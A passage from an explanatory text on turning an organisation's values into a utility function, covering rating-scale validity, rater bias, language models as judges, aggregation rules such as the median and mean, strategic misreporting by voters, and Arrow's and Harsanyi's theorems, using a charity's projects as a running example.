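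The objection about acceptability is stronger. A formula can be consistent and still contain a price that patients or voters refuse to accept. One reply is that choices imply a price even when nobody states one. If a hospital turns down a scanner that would save a life for £2 million and spends the money on shorter waits, it has acted as if the shorter waits were worth more. That doesn't mean people must settle every price in advance, since the hospital might reasonably want to look at each case first.

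De Neufville would use optimisation only to remove dominated options, which are those that another option equals or beats on every metric. People would then choose the project they prefer from the rest, without claiming it is the best.

| Project | Days of wheezing prevented | Weeks without essentials prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma clinic | 900 | 0 |
| Lease of dry flats | 600 | 90 |
| Advice line | 0 | 200 |
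| Food vouchers | 0 | 150 |

The advice line dominates the vouchers, so the board can drop the vouchers without discussing weights. It can't drop any of the other projects this way, but it doesn't need exact weights to choose between them. If a week without essentials is as bad as fewer than 3.3 days of wheezing, the clinic is best. If it is as bad as more than 5.5 days, the advice line is best, and the lease is best in between. A board member who says four days and one who says five would therefore both choose the lease.

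Van de Poll similarly recommends reporting results separately when people disagree about what they are worth. This suits a board with a few projects and time to discuss them. It is less useful with many metrics, because few options then dominate others. If ten metrics were unrelated, one option would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of beating a particular rival on all of them. A betting market or scheduling software also can't choose from a list of undominated options, so somebody still has to.

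### Values with a right amount

Another objection is that for many things more is not always better. A charity that never checks its applicants will lose money to fraud, while one that demands ten documents will turn away people who need help. An optimiser that maximises checking will check too much.

A utility function can peak at an intermediate value when more of something is better only up to a point. Woodward-Clyde measured formal training by counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3, then averaging over its professionals. In 1972 the committee set the ideal average at 2.25. Keeney and Nair worked out which mixtures of staff would produce each average and found that 2.25 was too high. To reach that average if a quarter of the staff had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need a doctorate.

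Nair lowered the ideal to 2.1 and gave it a utility of 1. Averages of 1.5 and 2.5 were about equally bad and got 0. In between, 1.7 got 0.5, while 1.8 and 2.3 both got 0.75. An optimiser with this curve would stop hiring people with doctorates once the average reached 2.1, unless hiring them improved another metric.

A peak can also mean that the metric is a means to something else. Keeney doesn't explain why 2.5 was too high, but it was probably because people with doctorates cost more and the firm needed engineers for routine work. If so, the peak would move whenever salaries or the type of work changed, and someone would have to redraw the curve. Separate metrics for expertise and cost might have stayed valid for longer.

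Some requirements need a limit instead of a curve. Van de Poll treats minimum standards of safety or service as constraints when no gain elsewhere can make up for missing them. A weighted sum can't guarantee that these standards are met, because a large enough gain on one metric will outweigh a failure on another. Woodward-Clyde's function is particularly unsuitable, since it gives 0.67 to a firm with excellent retained earnings and the worst possible results on everything else.

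If some compensation is acceptable, a threshold in the curve may work better. The charity could let utility rise steeply until a flat reaches 18°C and stay level above that. Heating a flat above 18°C would then add no utility, but an optimiser could still choose a flat at 17°C if it was much better in other ways. A threshold is also easier to use when outcomes are uncertain. Almost any heating system has some chance of leaving a flat below 18°C, so a strict constraint would rule out almost every option unless the charity also specified how much risk it would accept.

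These remedies work only for things that somebody has thought to measure. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, objects to the assumption that defining a value precisely enough makes it a suitable target. Her example is eighteenth-century German forestry, which the political scientist James Scott made famous. Foresters planted timber trees in regular rows and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, but the soil deteriorated without leaf litter and plant diversity, the trees became more vulnerable to storms and disease, and after several generations the forests began to die. The foresters could have set a minimum for undergrowth or given it a utility curve that peaked, but only if they had known that the timber depended on it.

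## What a score on a rating scale measures

A rating can reflect things that nobody thought to measure. A visitor who scored the health of the German forests from 0 to 10 might have marked them down because the trees looked sickly, even without knowing that the missing leaf litter was the cause. Organisations also use ratings when there is nothing obvious to count, such as when they ask how much good the youth club did.

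### Turning a vague question into a score

The charity can settle a bet on the average score, from 0 to 10, that three named evaluators will give its youth club next March after reading the club's records and visiting twice. It can't settle a bet on how much good the club did, because people could argue about the answer indefinitely. Similarly, anyone can look up the scores critics gave a film, though few people could define a good film. Forecasting the scores could also save the evaluators work. If traders forecast scores for 50 projects, the evaluators could score five chosen at random, and the charity could cancel the bets on the rest.

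Traders must predict how evaluators will score the club as well as how the club will perform, as with any bet that a person settles. If an evaluator would give the same club 8 in March and 4 in May, traders also have to guess the evaluator's mood. Asking for ratios reduces the problem, because an evaluator who overstates how much good every project did by the same proportion can still say correctly that the club did twice as much good as the advice line.

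The charity could sensibly bet on specific measures such as school attendance if they cover most of what the board cares about, since people with something to gain can interpret a vague question in their own favour. Otherwise, a rating scale may cover more, but the board needs to know what the scores mean before averaging them.

### Ordinal and interval scales

The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, so a 3 is better than a 2 by some unknown amount. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius is an example, because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30.

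Average ratings depend on the spacing between the numbers assigned to the answers, as they did when the board scored its housing schemes. Suppose the charity asks the tenants of two buildings how happy they are and codes "not too happy" as 1, "pretty happy" as 2 and "very happy" as 3. In building A, half the tenants answer 1 and half answer 3. In building B, everyone answers 2.

| Codes for the three answers | Average in A | Average in B | Happier building |
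|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 0, 2, 3 | 1.5 | 2 | B |

The tenants' answers are the same in every row, and each set of codes keeps them in the right order.

Some comparisons stay the same whatever numbers are used to label the steps of the scale. If half the tenants of building C answer 2 and half answer 3, C ranks above B under any labelling, because the share of tenants answering at or above each step is at least as large in C as in B. Economists call this first-order stochastic dominance.

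Adding up different people's scores also requires comparability, meaning that one person's 7 is the same as another's. Plant (2024), in *A Happy Probability About Happiness (and Other) Scales*, distinguishes this from linearity, meaning that each step on the scale represents the same change. He compares a scale that isn't linear to a crooked measuring stick, and scales that aren't comparable to sticks of different lengths.

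### Bond and Lang's argument

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang think that even C's lead over B is unreliable. Their argument in *The sad truth about happiness scales* (2019) starts from the fact that happiness varies among people who give the same answer. A survey with three options shows how many people choose "very happy" but not how happy they are.

Bond and Lang (2016), an earlier version of the paper, contains this example:

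| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier at every step. If happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and the boundaries between the three answers are set at 0 and 1, then group A has an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.59, while B has an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.68. Because B is more spread out, its least happy 13 per cent are unhappier than A's.

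Anyone who stretches the bottom of the scale enough can therefore put A ahead. One way is to replace each level of happiness x with −e^(−cx), which keeps everybody in the same order. For a group with average μ and standard deviation σ, the new average is

−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2)

With c = 2, group A averages about −0.74 and B about −0.76, so A now ranks as happier. Under the bell-curve assumption, some stretch reverses the ranking whenever the two spreads differ, and in large samples they almost always do. Bond and Lang conclude that such surveys can almost never rank two groups by average happiness without extra assumptions. They reversed the standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research, using transformations they consider plausible.

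Their argument holds even if everyone uses the scale in the same way. It isn't specific to happiness and would apply equally to evaluators who grade youth clubs as poor, fair or good.

The main dispute is about which transformations are plausible. In the example, c = 2 makes a unit of happiness just below the lower boundary count about seven times as much as the unit just above it.

### How uneven the steps are

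Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, show that changing the numbers assigned to the answers can reverse an effect only if the effect goes in different directions at different levels of happiness. For example, in American surveys from 1973 to 2006, they estimate that a doubling of national income per person went with a fall of about 3.7 percentage points in the share of people who were very happy, but also a fall of about 1.8 points in the share who were not too happy. With the answers coded 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly as income rose.

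The fall becomes a rise only if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". Kaiser and Vendrik concede that a ratio of this size might be plausible. But the original fall wasn't statistically significant, and neither is the rise, even if the top two answers count as equal. Bond and Lang get a significant rise because their method also lets happiness vary among people who give the same answer. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals highly speculative when relabelling alone can't produce them.

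Nobody had much direct evidence on how people space the steps until Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked them. Adults in the UK and the US rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, then dragged sliders along a line to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. The sliders started in random positions so as not to suggest an answer. Kaiser and Lepinteur summarised the unevenness of each person's steps as

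C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest possible standard deviation)

which is 0 for equal steps and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. Among the 883 people who passed the checks, the average was about 0.17. The ratio of 2.11 in the American example corresponds to a C of about 0.36, roughly twice as uneven. This comparison is only approximate, since people seem to use scales with three steps less evenly than longer ones.

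Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, containing more than 28,000 estimates. About 25 per cent of the results could change sign under a plausibly uneven scale, and about 60 per cent could if any order-preserving relabelling was allowed. Precise estimates and those from natural experiments were less likely to change sign. The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their signs. For example, the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied substantially even under plausible relabellings.

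This is the more worrying result for an organisation building a utility function, because the function has to specify trade-offs. Suppose the charity's lease moves tenants from 2 to 5 on the life scale and its advice line moves callers from 7 to 7.5. If all steps are equal, one tenant counts as much as six callers. If the lower steps are twice as wide as the upper ones, one tenant counts as much as twelve. The advice line would still score higher in the city of 200,000, since its lead was about tenfold, but a narrower lead could disappear.

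### Other evidence that the numbers mean something

Plant argues that we should expect roughly equal steps, because people who answer a survey usually want to be understood, and readers assume equal steps unless told otherwise. Treating happiness like the Richter scale, where each point is ten times the last, would be an odd way to communicate. Plant's review of the evidence finds that small departures from linearity and comparability are possible but would change few conclusions. In the worst case, researchers might have to conclude that women are happier than men instead of the reverse, and adjust some countries' rankings.

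Scores also predict what people do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) found in several countries that the lower people rated some part of their lives, such as a job, the more likely they were to leave it later. The relationship was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that the scores contain information, but weaker evidence that the steps between them are equal, because the chance of quitting may not rise evenly with unhappiness. Bond and Lang make a similar point about school tests, whose scores predict wages although they are generally regarded as ordinal.

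Response times could supply some of the information that Bond and Lang say is missing. People tend to answer faster when their feelings are far from the boundary between two answers, so someone who ticks "very happy" at once is probably happier than someone who hesitates between that and "pretty happy". In *Happy Times*, Liu and Netzer (2023) confirmed this effect in an online experiment and showed how to use it to test assumptions about the distribution of happiness. Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extended the method in *Time is Knowledge* to questions such as whether extra income adds less happiness as people get richer. A charity that surveys residents online could record response times at almost no cost.

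### How raters go wrong

Rating scales often have unclear end points. An evaluator who thinks 10 means "the best youth club imaginable" will give lower scores than one who thinks it means "no complaints". Even with clear end points, some raters are more lenient than others, and some use only the numbers from 6 to 8 while their colleagues use the whole scale. When the charity averages the scores, the raters who use the whole scale have more influence on which project comes top.

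Halo is the tendency for a general impression to affect scores for separate qualities. For example, a charming club leader may get high marks for bookkeeping from someone who has never seen the accounts. Halo is hard to detect because some people really are good at most parts of their job. Viswesvaran and Ones note in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance* that ratings of different aspects of performance are positively correlated and that halo alone doesn't explain the correlation.

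Raters can also change their standards over time. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that people reinterpret life-satisfaction scales as conditions change. After correcting for this using people's ratings of both their past and present lives, they found that Americans' wellbeing rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. They also use this reinterpretation to explain why Ukrainians report being about as satisfied as they were before the war. The correction assumes that people remember their past lives accurately, which they may not.

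The charity's ratings could drift in either direction. As its clubs improve, evaluators may come to expect more, so the scores stay flat. Evaluators may also become more generous because they know the staff and dislike awkward conversations, so the scores rise although the clubs are no better. Mixing a few old project files into each year's batch would help detect both kinds of drift. If a file that got 6 last year now gets 7, part of this year's improvement is probably drift.

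### How much of a rating is about the rater

In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) measured how much ratings depend on who gives them. They used two large sets of ratings collected to help managers develop. Each manager received scores on three aspects of performance from two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. With several raters per manager and several scores per rater, they could separate what raters agreed on from patterns peculiar to one rater.

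| Source of the variation in scores | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| The individual rater's tendencies | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, overall and on each aspect | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The small remainder came from whether the rater was a boss, a peer or a subordinate. A single score therefore reflected the rater more than twice as much as it reflected the manager.

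Using more raters helps if their tendencies are unrelated. In the first sample, if everything except the manager's performance were independent between raters, performance would account for about two thirds of the variation in an average of seven scores:

21 / (21 + 79/7) ≈ 0.65

Using one evaluator for every project would remove differences in leniency from the comparison between projects, but that evaluator's favourites would keep their advantage.

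Psychologists disagree about whether differences between raters are errors. Subordinates know how a manager treats them, while the manager's own boss may see only the quarterly figures. *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space* argues that differences between these groups may be equally valid views of the same person. *Rater source effects are alive and well after all* (Hoffman, Lance and colleagues, 2010) adds that earlier studies obscured these differences by using the wrong statistical models. The argument for treating differences as valid is stronger for groups than for two peers, though two peers may also have seen different work.

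If a nurse and a debt adviser give the advice line different scores, the charity should find out what each saw before treating the difference as random error. It may be better to ask the nurse only about health and the adviser only about debt.

### Rubrics, training and comparisons

The simplest way to fix unclear end points is to describe every level in words, as the charity did with its four levels of worry about money. A rubric does this for several criteria at once. For the youth club, one criterion could be safety, with 1 for "staff could not say who was in the building", 3 for "staff kept a register but had no plan for emergencies" and 5 for "staff kept a register and had practised the plan". The evaluators would score other criteria, such as friendships and help with school, separately. A rubric reduces disagreement about what to look at, but it can again leave out things that matter.

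Training can give raters a shared standard. They score the same sample cases, compare their answers with agreed scores and discuss the differences. The charity could use the twenty imaginary applications that the board decided earlier. To find out whether the training worked, it could have the raters score one set of unfamiliar cases before the training and a similar set afterwards.

Raters can also compare projects instead of scoring them. A lenient rater and a harsh one may agree that the club did more good than the food vouchers, even if one would give them 9 and 8 and the other 4 and 3. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparisons are less sensitive to raters who shift or compress the scale, but become impractical for large sets. Twenty projects make 190 pairs, and 300 applications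 make 44,850. Plain comparisons also produce only an order, so the charity would again not know how far apart the projects are, which a utility function needs.

### Measuring agreement between raters

An organisation can check how consistently its raters apply a scale by having them score the same cases. The percentage of identical scores can mislead, because raters who give nearly everything a 4 will often match by accident. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

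α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Observed disagreement is the average distance between scores for the same case, and expected disagreement is the average distance between any two scores in the whole set. The distance is the squared difference for interval scales, while ordinal scales and categories have their own distances. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing scores.

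Suppose two evaluators score four projects, in one of two ways:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 | Project 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide range | 1 and 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 | 0.89 |
| Narrow range | 4 and 4 | 4 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 4 | 0.13 |

In both rows, the evaluators agree on two projects and differ by one point on the other two, so the observed disagreement is 0.5. The expected disagreement is 4.57 in the wide range and 0.57 in the narrow one. A one-point difference between evaluators matters little when project scores run from 1 to 5, but it obscures almost all the differences between projects when every score is 4 or 5.

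Alpha also falls if one evaluator always scores a point higher than the other, whereas an ordinary correlation would be perfect. A high value of either doesn't mean that the scores are valid, which is to say that they measure what the organisation wants to know. For example, two evaluators who both judged youth clubs by the length of their annual reports would have a high alpha.

### Language models as raters

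A language model can score thousands of cases cheaply. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites an early finding that strong models matched human preferences over 80 per cent of the time on general chat tasks. More recent results vary widely depending on what the model is judging.

Agreement between raters was high in *SecRespond* (2026), which tested AI agents on responding to computer break-ins. Three models and a security expert graded the agents' work under the same rubric. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96, and 98 per cent were within one point of each other. Agreement was lower in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which compared a model's scores with the average of three volunteers' scores. The correlation was 0.58 for generated images, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for made-up acronyms.

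In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) found a similar difference within one set of material. Five models and three people rated answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The figures are average correlations between pairs of raters.

| What they rated | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
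| Whether the answer made things up | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

On the two more subjective questions, the models agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed with people much less. This gap was far smaller for the task's requirements, which raters could check. Averaging more models didn't solve the problem, because the average moved towards what the models had in common. Further training made the models use more of the scale but didn't bring their rankings much closer to people's.

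Some of the causes are known biases. Models can favour the first answer they see, longer answers, and their own writing, but *SecRespond* found little self-preference. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* avoids the effect of order by scoring each answer in a separate prompt. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that models grade essays more harshly than people do and penalise small errors that people overlook. It also cites a finding that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would make a panel of them less useful as a check.

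Rubrics sometimes help models. Huynh and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score school essays one criterion at a time, then added background and three sample essays to the instructions. They measured agreement with human scores by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two raters put every pair of essays in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. For word choice, the additions raised tau from 0.45 to 0.55 for GPT-4o but lowered it from 0.55 to 0.51 for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. An organisation therefore can't assume that a rubric that works better for one model will suit another.

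Revising a rubric until models agree is risky because they may agree more with each other without agreeing more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, apply rubrics to news summaries, medical conversations and chat. They then had a model rewrite the criteria that caused the most disagreement. On the news summaries, alpha, a measure of agreement between the models, rose by 0.07 from 0.58, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. Rewriting the same number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which criteria were rewritten. On the medical conversations and chat, rewriting had no clear effect on agreement between the models or with experts.

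He and colleagues had also found that rewording rules made verdicts more consistent, but Han and Kim checked the results against people's ratings. Their test suggests a check the charity should run before letting a model score its projects. Several people would independently score perhaps 50 past projects, and the model would score the same projects without seeing their answers. If the people's scores correlate at 0.5 with each other and the model's correlate at 0.45 with theirs, the model is nearly as good as another colleague. If the people barely agree among themselves, the charity should work on the question before assessing the model.

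## Combining the ratings of many people

Even if every rater understands the scale and uses it carefully, the charity still needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many scores into one. Suppose five residents score two projects from 0 to 10.

| | Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Project B | 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Project B, if two residents report 0 instead of 5 | 0, 0, 5, 10, 10 | 5 | 5 |

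Three of the five residents slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B. The charity would fund B if it used the mean score and A if it used the median, which is the middle score when the five are sorted. If the charity uses the mean, two of the residents who prefer A can get it funded by reporting 0 for B, which lowers B's mean from 7 to 5. These false reports would leave B's median at 5.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) notes that the median is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. The median works with any scores that people can put in order, whereas a mean needs equal steps between them. A few extreme answers also have little effect on it. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at a fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 lb, and the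 true weight was 1,198 lb. A few guesses of a million pounds would have made the mean far too high while barely changing the median.

### Merkle's yearly score

The cryptographer Ralph Merkle wants to run a whole country on a mean. Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, keeps the betting markets of Hanson's futarchy but replaces the vote on values with a survey. Once a year, each citizen reports a number from 0, for the worst possible year, to 1, for the best. The average is the annual collective welfare, ACW. Traders bet on a discounted sum of these averages:

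DCWᵢ = 0.05 × ACWᵢ + 0.95 × DCWᵢ₊₁

The first 20 years get about 64 per cent of the weight. Citizens judge only whether their own year was good, which Merkle thinks they are best qualified to do, and never have to judge a candidate or a bill. Everyone's rating counts equally. The dead stay in the average, either at 0 or at a number they chose in advance. Counting them at 0 would prevent the government from raising the average by letting unhappy people die.

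Hanson objected in *Merkle's Futarchy* that a citizen's best strategy is almost always to report exactly 0 or 1. Suppose a resident would honestly rate her year 0.6 if the council repaired her damp flat and 0.4 if it didn't. If she always answers honestly, traders expect the repair to add 0.2 to the total. If she reports 1 with the repair and 0 without it, they expect it to add 1, so her flat counts for five times as much. The rating then becomes a vote on whether the year was good. Hanson expects most people to give the same answer year after year, and thinks emotion could easily distort where they draw the line between good and bad.

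Such a vote would leave out a lot of information. For example, a resident whose life improves from terrible to bad would report 0 both times, so traders would see no benefit from the policy that helped her.

It is less clear how many people would bother to do this. In a city of 200,000, one person can change the average by at most 0.000005, so many might see no reason to answer dishonestly. But a tenants' union could tell all its members to report 0 until the council repaired their flats. A single member of a five-person panel also has far more influence than one resident of a city. Hanson prefers measures tied to an organisation's purpose, such as attendance for a conference, or how many people a charity helps and by how much. Measuring how much the charity helps each person would still require a metric or a rating.

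### Rules that resist misreporting

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that if there are at least three options, each of which can win, and people may have any preferences, the only strategy-proof rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

Misstating preferences to sway the result is easier to prevent if the options lie along a line and preferences have a single peak, meaning that each person has one favourite and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Suppose five residents want the advice line to get 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90 per cent of the budget. The mean is 50, and the resident who wants 20 can lower it to 46 by asking for 0. The median is 40. She can't lower it because her request is already below it, and asking for more than 40 would raise it.

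Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, proved that in this setting every strategy-proof rule that treats voters alike and never picks an option when everyone prefers another takes the median of the voters' ballots and any fixed ballots the organisation adds. There must be fewer fixed ballots than voters. Suppose three residents want to give the advice line nothing (0) and two want to give it everything (100). The plain median is 0. With four extra ballots at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the median is 40, which matches the two fifths who wanted everything. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, proved that spacing the extra ballots evenly gives the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional in this way.

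Moulin's result doesn't cover a resident who thinks the advice line should be run properly or not at all, since she might prefer both 0 and 100 to 40. She could sometimes gain by misreporting, but she could also end up worse off. According to *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026), when the median of an odd number of votes, n, decides the result, a voter needs to know at least (n + 1)/2 of the other ballots to rule out that risk. With five residents, that is three of the other four.

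Moulin's result also assumes that people care about the number itself. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give the example of three people rating a chatbot's answer. One thinks it deserves a 3 and expects the other two to give it a 6. By reporting 0, this person can lower the mean from 5 to 4 but can't change the median.

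When projects compete, people care about which one wins. Suppose the five residents had scored the projects like this:

| Resident | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Project B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

A wins on the median although four of the five residents prefer B. If resident 5 changes A's score from 6 to 0, A's median falls to 4 and B wins. *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017) finds that voters have less room to change the result this way with medians than with means. In its example, some voters can't help their favourite and the rest can move only one of the two medians, while almost any voter can move both means.

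Neither rule guarantees that the more popular project wins. *Are Condorcet and minimax voting systems the best?* (2018) gives examples for both in which 98 of 99 voters prefer the loser. With means, a single voter can outweigh the other 98. If 98 people give A 51 out of 100 and B 50, and the last person gives A 0 and B 100, B wins because its total is two points higher.

### What the median leaves out

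The median contains almost no information about how strongly people feel. In the opening example, B's median would be 5 whether the two enthusiasts gave it 6 or 10. If two residents had hated A and given it 0, A would still have won with a median of 6.

This makes the median a poor measure for the charity's city-wide survey. The lease helps 160 people out of 200,000 and the advice line helps 10,000. The mean rises slightly in both cases, but the median would probably not change, and the charity would appear to have achieved nothing. The median improvement among the people each project helped would avoid this problem, but it would not reflect how many people were helped.

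Medians can also be inconsistent with each other when the scores are connected, and so can means. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts each give internally consistent estimates of a country's output per worker, number of workers and GDP. The median estimates of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion.

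The charity would have this problem if its evaluators estimated the number of people helped, the benefit to each and the total benefit. It could calculate the total from the medians of the first two, but then an evaluator who cared about the total could misreport one of those estimates to change it. Dietrich and List prove that when three or more quantities are connected like this, no rule that treats evaluators equally and is neutral between their judgements is always both consistent and safe from manipulation.

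### Whether one person's 7 equals another's

In the opening example, the mean gives an enthusiast's four-point preference for B four times the weight of another resident's one-point preference for A. That may be wrong, since the enthusiasts might simply use bigger numbers.

The board can work out how wrong it would have to be to matter. If each of the enthusiasts' points is worth w of anyone else's, B wins as long as

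2 × 4 × w > 3 × 1

or w > 0.375. The board could doubt that the enthusiasts' 10s mean quite what they appear to and still be confident in choosing B.

Some organisations try to solve the problem by rescaling each person's scores, for example so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. With only two projects, each person's favourite then gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the ratings become a majority vote, which A wins by three to two. This rescaling assumes that the choice matters as much to someone who gave the projects 5 and 6 as to someone who gave them 6 and 10.

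It also makes the result depend on which other projects are on the list. Suppose the residents also score a terrible project, C, and all give it 0.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three who prefer A | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Each of the two who prefer B | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for all five | 4.2 | 4.5 | 0 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody wants C.

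Another method adjusts each person's scores so that everyone's have the same average and spread. This is useful when evaluators have scored the same projects and some are harsher than others. It would be a serious mistake in a survey of life satisfaction, because someone who has been miserable for years would end up with the same average as everyone else.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. He wanted a rule that works for any set of individual rankings and produces a complete and transitive group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking should agree. The group's order of A and B should depend only on how individuals order A and B, a condition that the rescaling above violates. Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all these conditions.

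Different reasonable rules can choose different winners from the same rankings. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, adapted here so that the options are the charity's projects.

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Advice line | Lease | Clinic |
| 4 | Advice line | Clinic | Lease |
| 9 | Lease | Clinic | Advice line |
| 4 | Clinic | Advice line | Lease |
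| 2 | Clinic | Lease | Advice line |

The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. The clinic wins with 25 points, ahead of the lease with 24 and the advice line with 20. Instant runoff eliminates the clinic, which has the fewest first places, and the advice line then beats the lease by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the projects two at a time. The advice line beats the lease by 12 to 11, the lease beats the clinic by 13 to 10, and the clinic beats the advice line by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one and the lease wins.

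Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out averaging scores, because scores contain more information than rankings. If a 6 means the same from everyone, and people don't change their scores when the list changes, adding project C can't affect whether A or B has the higher mean. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* attributes the theorem partly to treating people's preferences as impossible to compare. The charity could therefore avoid Arrow's result by assuming that preferences are comparable, but it would have to defend that assumption, and people could still score strategically.

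Eckersley warns that other impossibility theorems apply when a choice affects who is in the population. The average can rise because unhappy people leave, so the charity could raise its city's average just by rehousing the unhappiest residents in the next town. The total can rise because a huge number of people with barely tolerable lives arrive. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every complete ranking of populations has at least one such unwelcome implication. Merkle would decide on new members using market forecasts of existing members' welfare, which leaves newcomers out of the calculation. Eckersley would instead let the objective leave some comparisons undecided.

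### Harsanyi's argument for adding

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to add people's utilities together. Suppose every member ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does the group. Suppose also that the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, and prefers one gamble to another whenever they all do. Harsanyi's theorem says that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

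U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The median doesn't have this form, and a group that uses it can choose against the wishes of every member. Suppose one plan would give each of three residents a utility of 4, while another would pick one of them at random to get 10 and leave the other two with 3. Each resident's expected utility from the second plan is 16/3, or about 5.3, so all three prefer it. But the median utility under that plan is always 3, so a charity that maximised the expected median would choose the first.

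Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility gets. Utilities measured from choices between gambles have no common unit, so doubling one person's numbers and halving her weight gives the same group ranking. The theorem also doesn't turn ratings from 0 to 10 into utilities, which have to come from such choices.

The economist Peter Diamond also objected that the theorem's assumptions about the group leave out fairness. If two equally needy families want the same flat, a sum with equal weights gives no reason to toss a coin instead of handing the flat to one of them. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both families a chance.

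### Adding up functions that members submit

In *Ways to Choose A Futarchy Welfare Measure*, Hanson lists several alternatives to having a legislature write the measure. One is for every citizen to submit a complete welfare function over quantities such as GDP and unemployment. Each function would have to give values between 0 and 1, and the official measure would be the sum of all the functions. Hanson expects organisations to help people write their functions, and would charge anyone whose function is expensive to compute.

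At the charity, members would submit functions of the days of wheezing and the weeks without essentials that a project prevents. Limiting these functions to values between 0 and 1 is another form of rescaling, so a member who barely cares about any of the quantities gets as much influence as one whose child has asthma. Members can also exaggerate, as they can with Merkle's yearly score. Suppose a member's honest function rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the number of days of wheezing prevented rises from 0 to 1,000. The clinic, which prevents 900 days, scores 0.3 more than the lease, which prevents 600. If she expects a choice between those two, she can submit a function that stays at 0 up to 600 days and reaches 1 at 900, which raises the difference to 1 and more than triples her influence.

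### Fitting a function to choices between pairs

Hanson also suggests showing a random citizen two random packages of outcomes and asking which is better. A program would fit a function that predicts many such answers, and could ask more questions where the answers would improve the function most. People find these questions easier than writing a formula, and developers already train chatbots in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers, a "reward model" learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

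The usual formula for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model:

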